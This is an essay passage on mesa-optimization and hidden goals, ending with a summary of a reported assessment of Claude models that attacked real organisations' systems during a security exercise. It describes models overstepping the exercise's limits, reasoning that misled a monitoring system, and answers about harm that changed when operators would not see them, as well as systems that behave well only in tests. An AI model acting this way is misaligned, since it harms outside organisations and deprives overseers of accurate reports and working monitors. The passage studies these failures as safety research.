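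*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats mesa-optimization as a separate problem from goal misgeneralization, partly because an inner optimizer may conceal itself by design. But search alone doesn't make concealment possible. The Sokoban network, for example, compares routes but has no information about the people who trained it. To behave well for strategic reasons, a system needs a goal that extends beyond the present task, information about how people oversee it, and a way of choosing actions by their effect on that oversight. It doesn't need a single stable objective, because a planner shared by several shards could also select good behavior now to serve one of them later.

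A system that can plan in this way might find new ways to hide, and might first act against its designers when it gets an opportunity that never came up in testing.

A collection of heuristics could behave differently in tests even without a planner to work out that good behavior now would help it later. If training penalized bad behavior only in situations that looked like tests, the system could learn to avoid bad behavior only in those situations. It would probably be less dangerous than a planner, because it couldn't invent a new deception when the old one stopped working. But researchers who looked for a hidden goal and found none might trust the test results when they shouldn't.

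Shah and colleagues define misgeneralization without reference to a model's internal mechanism, but they suggest using interpretability to select models that produce good outputs for good reasons. They warn that this might instead select a model that can also deceive the interpretability tools.

### Finding the goal and replacing it

Some hopes for safety also depend on the mechanism that produces a system's behavior. If the system stores its goal in a separate, readable form, engineers might check the goal before release and replace it if it is wrong.

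The Sokoban network plans, but its objective is built in, so being a planner isn't enough to make a system's goal replaceable. A replaceable goal would also bring its own danger, since an attacker who gained access to the system could replace it.

Barnett worried that a tool designed to find a well-defined objective would fail on a system that switches between rules. Hubinger expected such a system to be fairly easy to interpret, because researchers could read the rules that select each objective. He was more concerned about systems whose objective changes in response to their own optimization, as people's goals seem to. The maze network is less encouraging than a system with readable rules would be, because editing all its known cheese channels gave only partial control over the mouse.

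If the network's behavior came from a collection of heuristics, engineers would have to find and correct each harmful one separately. They could remove one without disturbing the rest, and a single mistaken edit would do limited damage. But they would have no simple way to know when they had found all the harmful ones.

### Claude models that attacked real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. Each model was doing a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

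The models pursued their task persistently, worked around obstacles and caused real harm. This supports the view that behavior can be enough for concern, because the affected organizations would have suffered the same harm whatever mechanism produced the behavior. Anthropic judged the models reckless and biased in how they interpreted evidence, but found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight.

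The models' conduct doesn't establish what kind of objective they had, if any. Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts with edits to find out what influenced the models, and the results don't point to a single fixed goal of finishing the task no matter what. When the researchers gave an internal research model explicit permission to quit, it always quit soon after its original target became unavailable. Claude Opus 4.7 acted against a real company in about 69 percent of the unmodified replays, but in 23 percent of those with a notice that it didn't have permission.

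In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 was less responsive. At one decision point, when given stronger evidence that the target was real, the model mentioned this possibility in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. But it still took the next step toward an attack in about 45 percent of replays, the same as before. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90 percent of replays if it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40 percent if it came three turns earlier.

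This fading is expected if recent text activates a heuristic, and less expected if a planner treats the limits of the exercise as a fixed constraint. But a planner could lose track of an instruction, or give it less weight as its own recent actions accumulate. Editing the transcript changes what the model reads, so this method can't show whether the model compares plans internally.

The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable guide. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it considered that claim too strong, because it rested on what the models had written. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each of the incident's tool outputs in isolation, they judged 79 percent to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only about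 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic's interpretability tools gave weak evidence that the model's stated confidence didn't match its internal state. These results concern what the model represented about its surroundings and don't identify a goal.

A system could have a hidden goal even if none is visible, since a system that behaved well only as a means to something else would try not to reveal it. Still, attacking strangers' computers in a recorded test would be an odd strategy for such a system. Mythos 5's answers about real-world harm are more suggestive of a hidden goal. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when the question promised that operators wouldn't see the reply, and in 13 percent otherwise. It might have been controlling what its operators learned, or training might have taught it to sound more confident when it addresses them.

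The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. They found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, so a monitor can fail in this way even without a plan to deceive it.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of the runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The lower percentages therefore don't show that the newer models would be less reckless on real systems or in different tasks.
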